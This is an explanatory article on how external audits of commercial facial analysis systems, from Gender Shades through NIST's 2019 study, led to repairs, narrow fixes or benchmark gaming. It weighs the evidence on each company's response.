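# How external audits of AI systems change or distort what they measure

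## What an external audit measures and how it can change the result

An external audit of an AI system is a test by people outside the company that makes it, whether or not the company agreed. Companies respond to audits, and their responses can change the results of later tests. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit showed publicly that Microsoft's software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph failed far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and Microsoft released a new version. When *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft's software in October 2019, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of four groups was only 0.25 percentage points for gender, but 29.47 points for age.

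### Who audits, and with what access

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. A company's own staff conduct its internal audits. They can see the code and training data, but the company rarely shares the results, and outsiders give such audits little credence.

University researchers, civil society groups and newsrooms run many external audits. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Public laboratories also offer testing as a standing service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, runs a Face Recognition Vendor Test. Vendors, the companies that make or sell the audited systems, also hire firms to examine their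 products. In the European Union, the AI Act gives a formal role to "notified bodies", independent organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk systems before they go on the market. External auditors can still have interests of their own. Four of the six people who wrote *Saving Face* worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three companies they tested.

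How much an auditor can see depends largely on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts the usual arrangements by access. Internal teams have white-box access, a full view of the model and its training. Hired third parties typically get partial access, such as documentation and a controlled way to run tests. Researchers and civil society groups mostly have black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and see outputs.

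### How a black-box audit runs

The auditor picks a product, a task and the groups of people to compare, then assembles test items whose right answers the auditor knows or can establish. For a face audit, these are photographs, each labeled with the person's gender, skin tone or age, and the labels take some work to establish. Raji and colleagues, who used pictures of 80 celebrities, calculated each person's age by subtracting the date of birth from the date on the photograph. They judged skin tone partly from ethnicity labels on fan websites and partly by eye.

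The auditor then sends every item through the product's programming interface (API), the channel that paying customers use, and stores the outputs. The auditor marks each output right or wrong using a scoring rule, and choosing that rule also requires judgement. Amazon's software gave age as a range, so the team counted an estimate as correct if it fell within eight years of the true age, and applied that margin to all three products. A tighter margin could have produced quite different scores from the same outputs.

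Last, the auditor calculates a score for each group and publishes it. Many audits report on intersectional subgroups, which share two attributes, such as darker-skinned women, because an average over all women or all darker-skinned people can hide a failure that mostly affects people in both groups. Auditors often name the vendor too, since publicity adds pressure to act. If other people later use the same items and scoring rule to compare systems, the test has become a benchmark.

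### Errors, thresholds and disparities

To see what the published numbers mean, suppose a system compares two photographs and reports whether they show the same person. For each of two groups, A and B, an auditor submits 100 pairs that show the same person and 100 pairs that show two different people. The system gives each pair a confidence score from 0 to 100 and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the vendor or the customer can set. A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a missed match is a pair of the same person that the system fails to match. Each group's error rate is the share of its 200 answers that are wrong.

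| Threshold | Group | False positives (of 100) | Missed matches (of 100) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | A | 2 | 4 | 3% |
| 80 | B | 8 | 6 | 7% |
| 95 | A | 0 | 12 | 6% |
| 95 | B | 1 | 23 | 12% |

A disparity is the difference in error rate or accuracy between two groups. At a threshold of 80, the disparity is 4 percentage points in overall error and 6 in false positives. At 95, the system needs a higher confidence score to report a match, so it produces fewer false positives but misses more true matches. The disparity in false positives shrinks to 1 point, while the disparity in overall error grows to 6. The software is the same in all four rows. Someone worried about wrongful arrests would look at the false positives and prefer the higher threshold, but the lower one would suit someone more concerned with missed matches that lock people out of their own accounts.

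The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was about which definition of fairness to use. ProPublica reported that the program's false positives fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, calibration, under which a given risk score goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both claims. Further testing could not have settled which definition should count.

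### The slice and the whole

The audited slice is the set of tasks, groups of people, inputs and settings that an audit tests. Most readers mainly want to know how the system will perform in use. For example, a police force that wants to know how software will do on stills from a street camera will usually rely on its score for posed, well-lit portraits. The important measure is therefore the gap between performance on the slice and performance in use.

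That gap can be wide before anyone has reacted to an audit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that many hospitals use to warn of sepsis. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Liu and colleagues note that vendors usually develop such systems for a population, task or setting that differs from the buyer's, so many buyers cannot rely on vendors' performance figures.

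Performance in use is also hard to observe, because the correct answers may come late or never. Auditors mostly have to estimate the gap between audit results and performance in use indirectly, by testing another task, another group or fresh items. The age scores in *Saving Face*, for example, were evidence of how far the repair of Microsoft's gender classifier had carried over to another task.

### Goodhart, Campbell and reactivity

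Long before AI audits existed, economists and social scientists encountered measures that change what they measure. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a seemingly steady statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark, now known as Goodhart's law, appears in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*.

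The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the inspection of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that have set a target like to show success, and may let manipulation pass in order to claim it. This applies to auditors and regulators as much as to vendors.

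Campbell's law describes a second kind of damage. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it should monitor. One of his examples is police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, which raised the share of crimes recorded as solved but made justice worse.

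Another of Campbell's cases resembles what AI vendors can do with a public test. In Texarkana, a school programme paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to specific items on the final test. They defended this by pointing out, correctly, that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice, and Campbell concluded that societies should seek out such safeguards and make them permanent. His law therefore applies to external audits, but it is not an argument against them.

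Sociologists use the more neutral term "reactivity". Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) uses it for the way people change their behaviour because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them. The paper studied how American law schools responded to published rankings. Schools put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high admission test scores, because those scores counted towards a school's rank. Some of the schools' responses were plain gaming, and others were policy changes that a dean could defend. Reactivity covers both, as well as cases in which a school finds a real weakness and fixes it, whereas Goodhart and Campbell described only what goes wrong.

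### Four ways an audit alters its object

An audit changes the result most directly when the vendor retrains or adjusts the model and the next score improves. If the improvement appears on the audited slice but much less, or not at all, outside it, the repair is narrow. A vendor could also do what the Texarkana contractors did. Raji and colleagues took their celebrity photographs from a public collection, and they accept that any company they test could add the same pictures to its training data, so they expect their benchmark to become obsolete.

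A vendor can also leave the product alone and change what the tester sees, by supplying a special version or a setting that customers do not use. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions while it ran. Vadlamani and colleagues cite that scandal as a warning about benchmarks, along with a 1990s dispute between Pendragon Software and Sun Microsystems over Sun's results on Pendragon's CaffeineMark test. Settings can also differ without any deceit. If an auditor leaves the threshold at 80 and a customer sets it at 95, the audit has in effect tested a different system from the one the customer uses.

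Companies can also restrict access to a system after it is audited. IBM, one of the companies in Gender Shades, removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, and the vendor Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall after a follow-up audit had included it. Such restrictions make the next audit harder and more expensive, even though large business customers may still be using the software. Raji and colleagues say that withdrawing a faulty product may nevertheless be the right thing to do.

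Some effects of an audit do not involve the vendor. A balanced test of faces needs many photographs of people from groups underrepresented in existing collections, and those people may never learn that their pictures are in it. Published scores also affect what the public and lawmakers believe. Several American legislative proposals recommended making results from Gender Shades or NIST's benchmarks a condition for accrediting facial recognition products. *Saving Face* argues that a benchmark audit can give grounds to halt a deployment, but that a good score alone cannot justify one, because the purpose of an audit is to "expose blind spots rather than validate performance".

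### Improvement and distortion

Most auditors want the system to change. A vendor that fixes an error found by an audit for all its users and a vendor that games the test have both reacted to measurement, so change alone is not a sign of distortion. The two cases can be told apart by checking whether performance in use improved and whether the gap between performance on the audited slice and performance in use widened.

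Suppose another invented system is right 80% of the time on the audited slice and 75% of the time in everyday use before its audit. The vendor makes repairs in response, and a re-audit later tests the same system to see what changed. If both figures have risen by 15 points, everyday accuracy has improved as much as the audit score. If the slice has risen to 98% and everyday use to 80%, the repairs have still improved everyday accuracy by 5 points, but they have also widened the gap from 5 points to 18. A reader who takes the new score as a description of the product will overestimate its everyday accuracy by more than before.

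The facial analysis figures look like such a mixture. In October 2019, Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.10 points between its best-served and worst-served groups on gender. The gap was 0.25 for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had released new versions after public audits. A comparison of three companies cannot prove the cause, but this one is consistent with the audits having led to substantial repair. The evidence that the repair stopped at gender is weaker. Microsoft and Amazon both had age gaps of about 29 points, but *Saving Face* has no age scores from before the audits, and age was the hardest or nearly the hardest task for all three products. Raji and colleagues accordingly write only that audits "may" give companies a reason to fix just the tasks on which the public has seen them fail.

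## The Gender Shades audit and the companies' response

The Gender Shades audit grew out of a problem with an art installation. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, worked on a projection that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking program it used did not work reliably on darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate the installation in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tried photographs of herself on other commercial programs. In several cases they detected no face, and when they did detect one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

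In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers to find out how general the problem was. Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, but by the time the paper appeared she had joined the research division of Microsoft, one of the companies they had audited.

### The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Existing face datasets were badly suited to comparing accuracy across skin types and genders. Buolamwini and Gebru labeled two of them by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender and age. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a classifier could have failed on all of them and still scored above 95%.

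The two researchers therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). All six ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and people's skin colours in the two regions are near opposite ends of the human range. Members of parliament are also public figures whose portraits governments post online under permissive licences. In the set, 21.3% of the people were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

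The team classified skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer and which has six types from light to dark. Three annotators, including the two authors, labeled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final skin types. Because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type, the team merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. The gender labels came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. All three products offered only "male" and "female", and none of the vendors explained whether these meant biological sex or gender identity.

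Official portraits are easy to classify because the sitter cooperates and the light is fairly even. Buolamwini and Gebru knew this when they chose the portraits as an "optimistic sample", and they expected higher error rates on less controlled pictures.

### What the first test found

The auditors tested three products in April and May 2017. They chose Microsoft's and IBM's because of the companies' market share. They included Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to do better on people from the region where their developers work, and they wanted to see whether the same held for gender classification. The table gives the percentage of each group whose gender the product got wrong.

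| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought all three products were usable. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. According to MIT News, two of the systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women of the darkest skin type, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. Darker skin alone does not fully explain the errors, because Face++ made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

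Poor photographs were another possible explanation, since the Nordic portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this on the 437 South African portraits alone, which matched the European ones in resolution and included people of both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed: 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. All of Microsoft's errors on this subset were on darker-skinned women.

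Even so, skin colour itself may not be the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018) tested the company's own classifier by digitally lightening the skin in portraits of 212 darker-skinned women and leaving the rest of each picture alone. Most scores barely changed. Depending on the method of lightening, the classifier corrected its answer for only 5 or 9 of the women, and the team concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That conclusion is slightly too strong. The classifier had misjudged only about 37 of the women before, so lightening corrected roughly a seventh to a quarter of its errors.

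Hair length was another possible cause, because the classifier was right on 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and only 75% of those with short hair. But when the team ran other classifiers on pictures cropped to exclude the hair, the gap between groups remained. The evidence pointed instead to make-up and to differences around the lips, eyes and cheeks. The disparity affects these women whatever its cause, but a vendor that only adds a wider range of skin tones to its training data may miss the features that cause most of the errors.

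### Notice first, names later

Computer security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The Gender Shades auditors adapted this practice for reporting unequal error rates and called it coordinated bias disclosure. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the company names removed. The public release, with names, began 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, with an article in *The New York Times*. Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February. The release also included updated results for IBM, which had acted during the notice period.

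Earlier audits had often kept the vendors anonymous, which gave the public no company to question, or examined only one, which put no pressure on its rivals. The auditors reasoned that companies named side by side would watch each other, and that once one announced a repair, the others would have to follow or be left with the product that still failed. A comparison of well-known firms was also more likely to interest the press. The audit tested APIs that other developers build into their own software, so an error could pass into many applications whose makers had never tested for it.

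### The re-audit of August 2018

All three companies released new versions after the December notice: IBM after 66 days, the day before Buolamwini's conference talk, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports the results of running the same benchmark again on 21 August 2018, this time including two vendors that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and a small company called Kairos. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for its worst-served and best-served subgroups.

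| Product | Named in Gender Shades | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.37 |

The error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points for IBM's product, by 30.4 for Face++'s and by an amount in between for Microsoft's. The benchmark has about 270 portraits of darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's product went from roughly 56 mistakes on them to about 4. The products did not get worse on the other groups. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and accuracy on lighter-skinned men remained near-perfect.

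IBM was the first to release a new version and ended with by far the widest gap of the three. Its overall error rate fell by nearly two thirds, but its error rate on darker-skinned women fell only by half, to 16.97%. As a result, darker-skinned women's share of IBM's mistakes rose from three fifths to about four fifths. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for this group after leaving out answers below a high confidence threshold. But IBM's own researchers, Muthukumar and colleagues, tested the version available that August on a similar set of portraits and got 17.5%, which supports the auditors' figure.

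Amazon's and Kairos's products made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women were 31.37% and 22.50%, respectively. Both rates fall within the range for the three named products in 2017.

### Did the audit cause the repair?

Others soon simplified the result. Penn HCI teaches in its course slides that the companies the auditors contacted improved and that "those uncontacted did not". The contacted companies did improve, but the re-audit could not have shown whether the uncontacted ones, Amazon and Kairos, had improved, because nobody had run the benchmark on them in 2017. With only one measurement, Amazon's 31% error rate on darker-skinned women could have been a fall from 45% or a rise from 25%.

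The two sets of vendors also differed from the start. The auditors had chosen the first three largely for their size and reach. They added Amazon after reports that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by the first audit. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Kairos's chief executive credited the research with inspiring a new algorithm, which the company released in October 2018. Amazon made a large update in November. If the re-audit had taken place at the end of the year, the results for Amazon and Kairos might have been much closer to those for the original three.

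The companies' statements and actions are better evidence of a cause, and that evidence is strongest for Microsoft. On 26 June 2018, Microsoft announced its update as a response to "recent concerns" that such products worked worst on darker-skinned women, and the announcement linked to the Gender Shades project. The team had expanded its training and test datasets, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018), published in *Fortune*, reported the update alongside the audit's 20.8% error rate, the kind of publicity the auditors had counted on.

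In a statement quoted by Quartz in February 2018, IBM said it had been working on a more accurate service for nine months. That work would have started around May 2017, while Buolamwini and Gebru were still testing and about seven months before they sent their notice. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the new model used half a million images with "balanced types" and a different neural network. He said it "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had checked it against the questions Buolamwini raised, "including her benchmark". He later told Valley News that he had answered her email "pretty much right away". IBM had an interest in appearing to have found the problem first. But if its dates are right, the audit did not start IBM's work, though it may have sped it up or redirected it.

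Face++ improved the most, but the least is known about it. The auditors found little public response from Megvii, the maker of Face++, but they searched only English-language sources. General progress in computer vision over the fifteen months could explain some of the improvement at all three companies, and large drops are easier when error rates start high. Neither point easily explains why Microsoft's highest error rate fell by more than 90%.

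Amazon's later results come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its gap was more than 31 points in August 2018, and *Saving Face* measured a gap of half a point on gender in October 2019. The two figures are not strictly comparable because *Saving Face* used celebrity photographs, but the photographs alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The cause remains unclear because Amazon's November 2018 update came after Gender Shades had made the subject famous but before *Actionable Auditing* publicly named the company in January 2019.

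The other question is whether the companies had improved their products generally or only their results on the benchmark. The auditors said they had not shared the benchmark with any company between the two tests, which makes it less likely that the companies simply trained on its images. But this was weak protection, because *Gender Shades* invited readers on its first page to download the dataset from the project's website and gave enough detail to rebuild it. At IBM, Muthukumar and colleagues did rebuild it, with 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They accessed the images in January 2018, after the private notice and before the public release. They say they did not use the original because of its terms of use.

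Nothing indicates that IBM trained its product on these portraits, and a product that had memorised them would hardly have failed on 17.5% of the darker-skinned women in the set. The near-perfect scores of Microsoft and Face++ are harder to interpret. The auditors raised the possibility that these models were overfitted, meaning tuned so closely to this benchmark that they would do worse on other diverse faces, and proposed a second balanced collection as a check. Microsoft's small gender gap in *Saving Face* partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the improvement carried over to different people and less uniform pictures.

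Nobody can now repeat the original comparison. IBM and Microsoft have withdrawn the products that guessed gender from faces, and the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, no longer supplies the portraits. According to its page *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, European data protection law now covers many of them. The group has offered the products' original outputs for study instead.

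### Is classifying gender the same as recognising a face?

When the re-audit became public, Amazon replied that the auditors had tested the wrong function. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes two functions of its Rekognition product. Facial analysis identifies features of a face, such as whether it is smiling, wears glasses, or looks male or female. Customers mostly use it to search photo collections. Facial recognition checks whether two pictures show the same person, and this is the function that police use to look for suspects. Wood writes that the two use completely different technology and training data, so the error rate of one cannot be used to judge the other. He also objects that the auditors tested a version older than the November update,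 and that Amazon's own retest with the update found no significant difference between ethnic groups.

*Note to Press*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes the same objection, mainly to journalists. ITIF accepts that some facial analysis products have done worse on darker and female faces. It criticizes *The New York Times* and others for going straight from errors in guessing gender to the dangers of police surveillance, when police do not use such software to determine the gender of the people they meet.

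Buolamwini answered that a company should check every product that analyses human faces. WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* quotes a post in which she wrote that if a company has sold one such product with a demonstrated bias, its others are unlikely to be free of bias. She had told MIT News a year earlier that developers use the same data-driven techniques to guess a gender, unlock a phone and search for a suspect. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that 26 researchers then rejected Amazon's defence in an open letter and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. VentureBeat reports that the letter also warned of automation bias, people's tendency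 to think a machine's decision more correct than it is.

Amazon and ITIF are right that a 31.37% error rate in guessing gender can't be converted into an estimate of how often Rekognition would match an innocent person to a suspect's photograph. The auditors had caused some of the confusion, since Wood could quote their stated aim of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products". *Gender Shades* had been more careful and left identification and verification, the two forms of face matching, to future work.

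But Buolamwini's reply holds even if this error rate predicts nothing about Amazon's other face products. Amazon was selling a product that misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women in well-lit portraits, and its customers had apparently not noticed, which is a good reason to test the others. Even if the products were trained on separate data, both datasets could have too few images of the same groups. Wood answered that Amazon had tested its face recognition and found no false matches at its recommended threshold, but outsiders had no easy way to check this. Later in 2019, NIST examined face-matching software from most of the industry and found large differences in false positives between racial groups, so Buolamwini's suspicion was sound for the field as a whole, whether or not it was right about Rekognition.

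## Repairs that stop at the audited task or metric

Gender Shades and its re-audit tested only how well products guess a person's gender, but commercial facial analysis products also estimate age, detect smiles and recognise celebrities. In October 2019 Raji and colleagues tested Microsoft's, Amazon's and Clarifai's products on five tasks. Their benchmark, CelebSET, has 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, split equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The table gives each product's overall accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points between its best-served and worst-served subgroups. For finding a face, it uses average precision instead, which also penalises false detections.

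| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.94 (0.25) | 99.75 (0.50) | 85.97 (19.10) |
| Age | 74.09 (29.47) | 58.40 (29.10) | 55.24 (11.21) |
| Name | 98.69 (3.90) | 87.25 (6.71) | 95.00 (10.50) |
| Smile | 79.94 (8.02) | 94.16 (9.75) | 56.19 (3.00) |
| Finding the face | 93.56 (4.25) | 99.25 (0.75) | 99.31 (0.50) |

Each subgroup has 400 images, so one image changes a subgroup's score by 0.25 points. Microsoft's product got the gender wrong in one image out of 1,600 and Amazon's in four, and their gender gaps differ by one image. Clarifai's gap of 19.10 points amounts to about 76 images. Its product was the best of the three at finding faces and beat Amazon's at naming people, so it was not weak overall. Clarifai was the only unaudited company in the test, so something other than the lack of an audit could still explain its wide gender gap.

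These scores would miss some weaknesses. A product can name only the celebrities on its vendor's list, so Raji and colleagues looked up the ethnicity of the people on two lists. Of the names they could match, 74.5% on Clarifai's list were white and 8.2% were Black, compared with 37.3% and 21.1% on their estimate of Microsoft's list. A test on 80 of the most photographed celebrities would not reveal this difference, though a customer with pictures of less famous Black actors would soon notice it.

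### What the age gap can support

Darker-skinned women were the worst-served group in both of the 29-point age gaps. This pattern would appear if companies had repaired only the failures the public had seen, but it could also have several other causes.

There are no age scores from before the audits, so Microsoft's gap may already have been 29 points, or the repair may have narrowed it from, say, 45. Age is also harder to classify than gender, where these products choose between only two options. A product that gets gender right 99.94% of the time can't have a large gap, but one that gets age wrong in a quarter of the pictures can.

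The subgroups also differ in average age, which is 32 for the lighter-skinned women, 37 for the darker-skinned women, 39 for the lighter-skinned men and 41 for the darker-skinned men. A product that is better at judging younger faces would do best on the lighter-skinned women, which could explain part of Microsoft's gap. Age could explain little of Amazon's gap, because the lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women it compares are only two years apart on average. Each subgroup has just 20 people, so one celebrity's photographs make up 5 points of its score, and a product that consistently misjudged six people would lose 30 points.

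Clarifai had the narrowest age gap, 11.21 points, mainly because its product did badly on everyone. No audit had reached the company, so its narrow gap is some evidence against the idea that audits explain the pattern. But darker-skinned women were no better off with Clarifai. The published averages by sex and skin tone imply that its product judged their ages correctly at most about 50% of the time, compared with about 54% for Microsoft's.

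After these corrections, the scores still show that a product with near-equal accuracy on gender could have unequal accuracy on age, even when the company had responded to an audit. They don't show whether Microsoft and Amazon had ignored age or had worked on it with less success.

Audits can miss groups of people, just as they can miss tasks. Raji and colleagues mention that a face check locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. Neither CelebSET nor the Gender Shades benchmark could have exposed this problem, because both sorted everyone into women and men.

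### The 2021 retest

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) ran CelebSET through Microsoft's and Amazon's products again and found that age accuracy had fallen by 21.22 points to about 53% for Microsoft, and by 17.46 points to about 41% for Amazon. Gender accuracy had barely changed. Accuracy on smiles had risen by 12.94 points for Microsoft and fallen by 5.54 for Amazon. The team suggested that fixing one task might have damaged another, but said that confirming this would require access to the algorithms. If they are right, a company's response to an audit can make its product worse outside the part that was audited.

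The age figures are weak evidence for this because the two teams may have marked the answers differently. Jaiswal and colleagues counted an age as correct if it was within four years of the truth. In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues used an "8-year acceptance margin", which most naturally means within eight years of the truth but could also mean a window eight years wide, as in Jaiswal and colleagues' rule. Amazon's product returns age ranges, and Jaiswal and colleagues used the midpoint of each range. The main text of *Saving Face* does not give a method for handling these ranges.

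If the margin did shrink from eight years to four, the scores would have fallen even if the software had stayed the same. Suppose a product's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. If 74% of Microsoft's estimates fall within eight years, the standard deviation is about 7 years, and only about 43% would fall within four years. The same calculation takes Amazon from 58% to about 32%. Both products scored roughly 10 points higher than this in the retest, which would mean they had become better at judging age. If both teams instead used the four-year margin, the products' accuracy did decline.

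The gaps between subgroups had meanwhile narrowed, from 29.47 to 16 points for Microsoft and from 29.10 to 19.25 for Amazon, but darker-skinned women were still the worst served. A stricter margin could also have narrowed the gaps, so this is not firm evidence of progress either.

### The same task on different pictures

Jaiswal and colleagues also found better evidence of narrow repair by testing the same task on different photographs. They used the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 high-resolution portraits of Americans with neutral expressions and standard lighting, and 7,000 images from FairFace, a more varied collection drawn from the photo site Flickr. The next table gives the gap in gender accuracy on unaltered pictures, in percentage points, for three vendors that earlier audits had named.

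| Collection | Subgroups | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Chicago Face Database | 8 | 0.96 | 7.69 | 21.25 |
| FairFace | 14 | 20.20 | 10.00 | 15.80 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for Face++, although comparing more subgroups tends to produce a wider gap by chance. In the 2018 re-audit, its error rate on darker-skinned women had dropped to about 4%. On the Chicago portraits, which should be among the easiest photographs to classify, it misjudged at least a fifth of the Black women. The audit had covered the same task, the same vendor and much the same group of people, but the low error rate still did not carry over to these portraits.

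Nobody ran the Chicago portraits through Face++ before Gender Shades, so Face++ may have improved on those portraits too, after performing even worse at the start. Styling may partly explain the difference. Muthukumar and colleagues had linked errors on darker-skinned women to make-up, and celebrities and politicians probably wear more of it in their pictures than the people in the Chicago set.

Microsoft's gender repair held up on the Chicago portraits. On FairFace, the product had a 20.20-point gap and did worst on Black men, but most of that gap probably comes from failing to find faces. It found a face in only 5,717 of the 7,000 images, or 82%, and its gender accuracy was about 80%, so the team evidently counted each missed face as a wrong answer.

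Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested face detection on digitally corrupted pictures. They took 66,662 pictures from four collections and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, graininess and artificial snow, at five strengths. In May 2021 they sent more than five million images to products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They counted an error whenever a product found a different number of faces in the corrupted picture than in the original.

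In one of the collections, which consists of video frames labeled for skin type and lighting, the products made errors on 9.7% of the corrupted pictures of darker-skinned people and 8.5% of those of lighter-skinned people. Lighting mattered more, with error rates of 12.5% in dim scenes and 7.8% in bright ones. Dooley and colleagues put the error rate on clean pictures far below 1%, so an audit that used only clean pictures would have found almost no errors. Error rates were slightly higher for men than for women in three of the four collections, and highest for darker-skinned men. A vendor that had concentrated on darker-skinned women because of the earlier audits could easily have overlooked darker-skinned men.

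Dooley and colleagues also checked how well Amazon's product guessed gender on the video frames, using the gender that each person had stated. It was wrong on 9.1% of the clean frames and 21.6% of the corrupted ones, compared with 0.25% of CelebSET in 2019. But the team makes no causal claims and had no scores from before the audits, so the results don't show whether the companies' repairs had widened the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other pictures.

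### Disparities in matching faces

NIST's December 2019 study examined face matching, the function that police use to look for suspects. According to the website Privacy SOS, the study covered 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. NIST found that most of the algorithms were less accurate for some groups than for others.

The widest differences were in false positives. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, some algorithms had a false positive rate for people from East Africa as much as 100 times the baseline, according to the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group. In one-to-many matching, which searches a whole database for one face, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false positives for African American women. Not every algorithm showed this difference, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, according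 to Price's (2019) summary of the findings, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

The trade group's defence is that an algorithm can have different error rates for different groups and still be highly accurate for all of them. This is a fair point about a single comparison, but a search makes many. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tabulates disparities for one-to-one algorithms, each algorithm's threshold allows only 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. At that rate, checking one photograph against 1.6 million mugshots of other people would produce about 48 false matches. Search systems therefore need far stricter thresholds, and a group with a higher false match rate will still suffer a disproportionate share of the false matches that remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical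 Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026.
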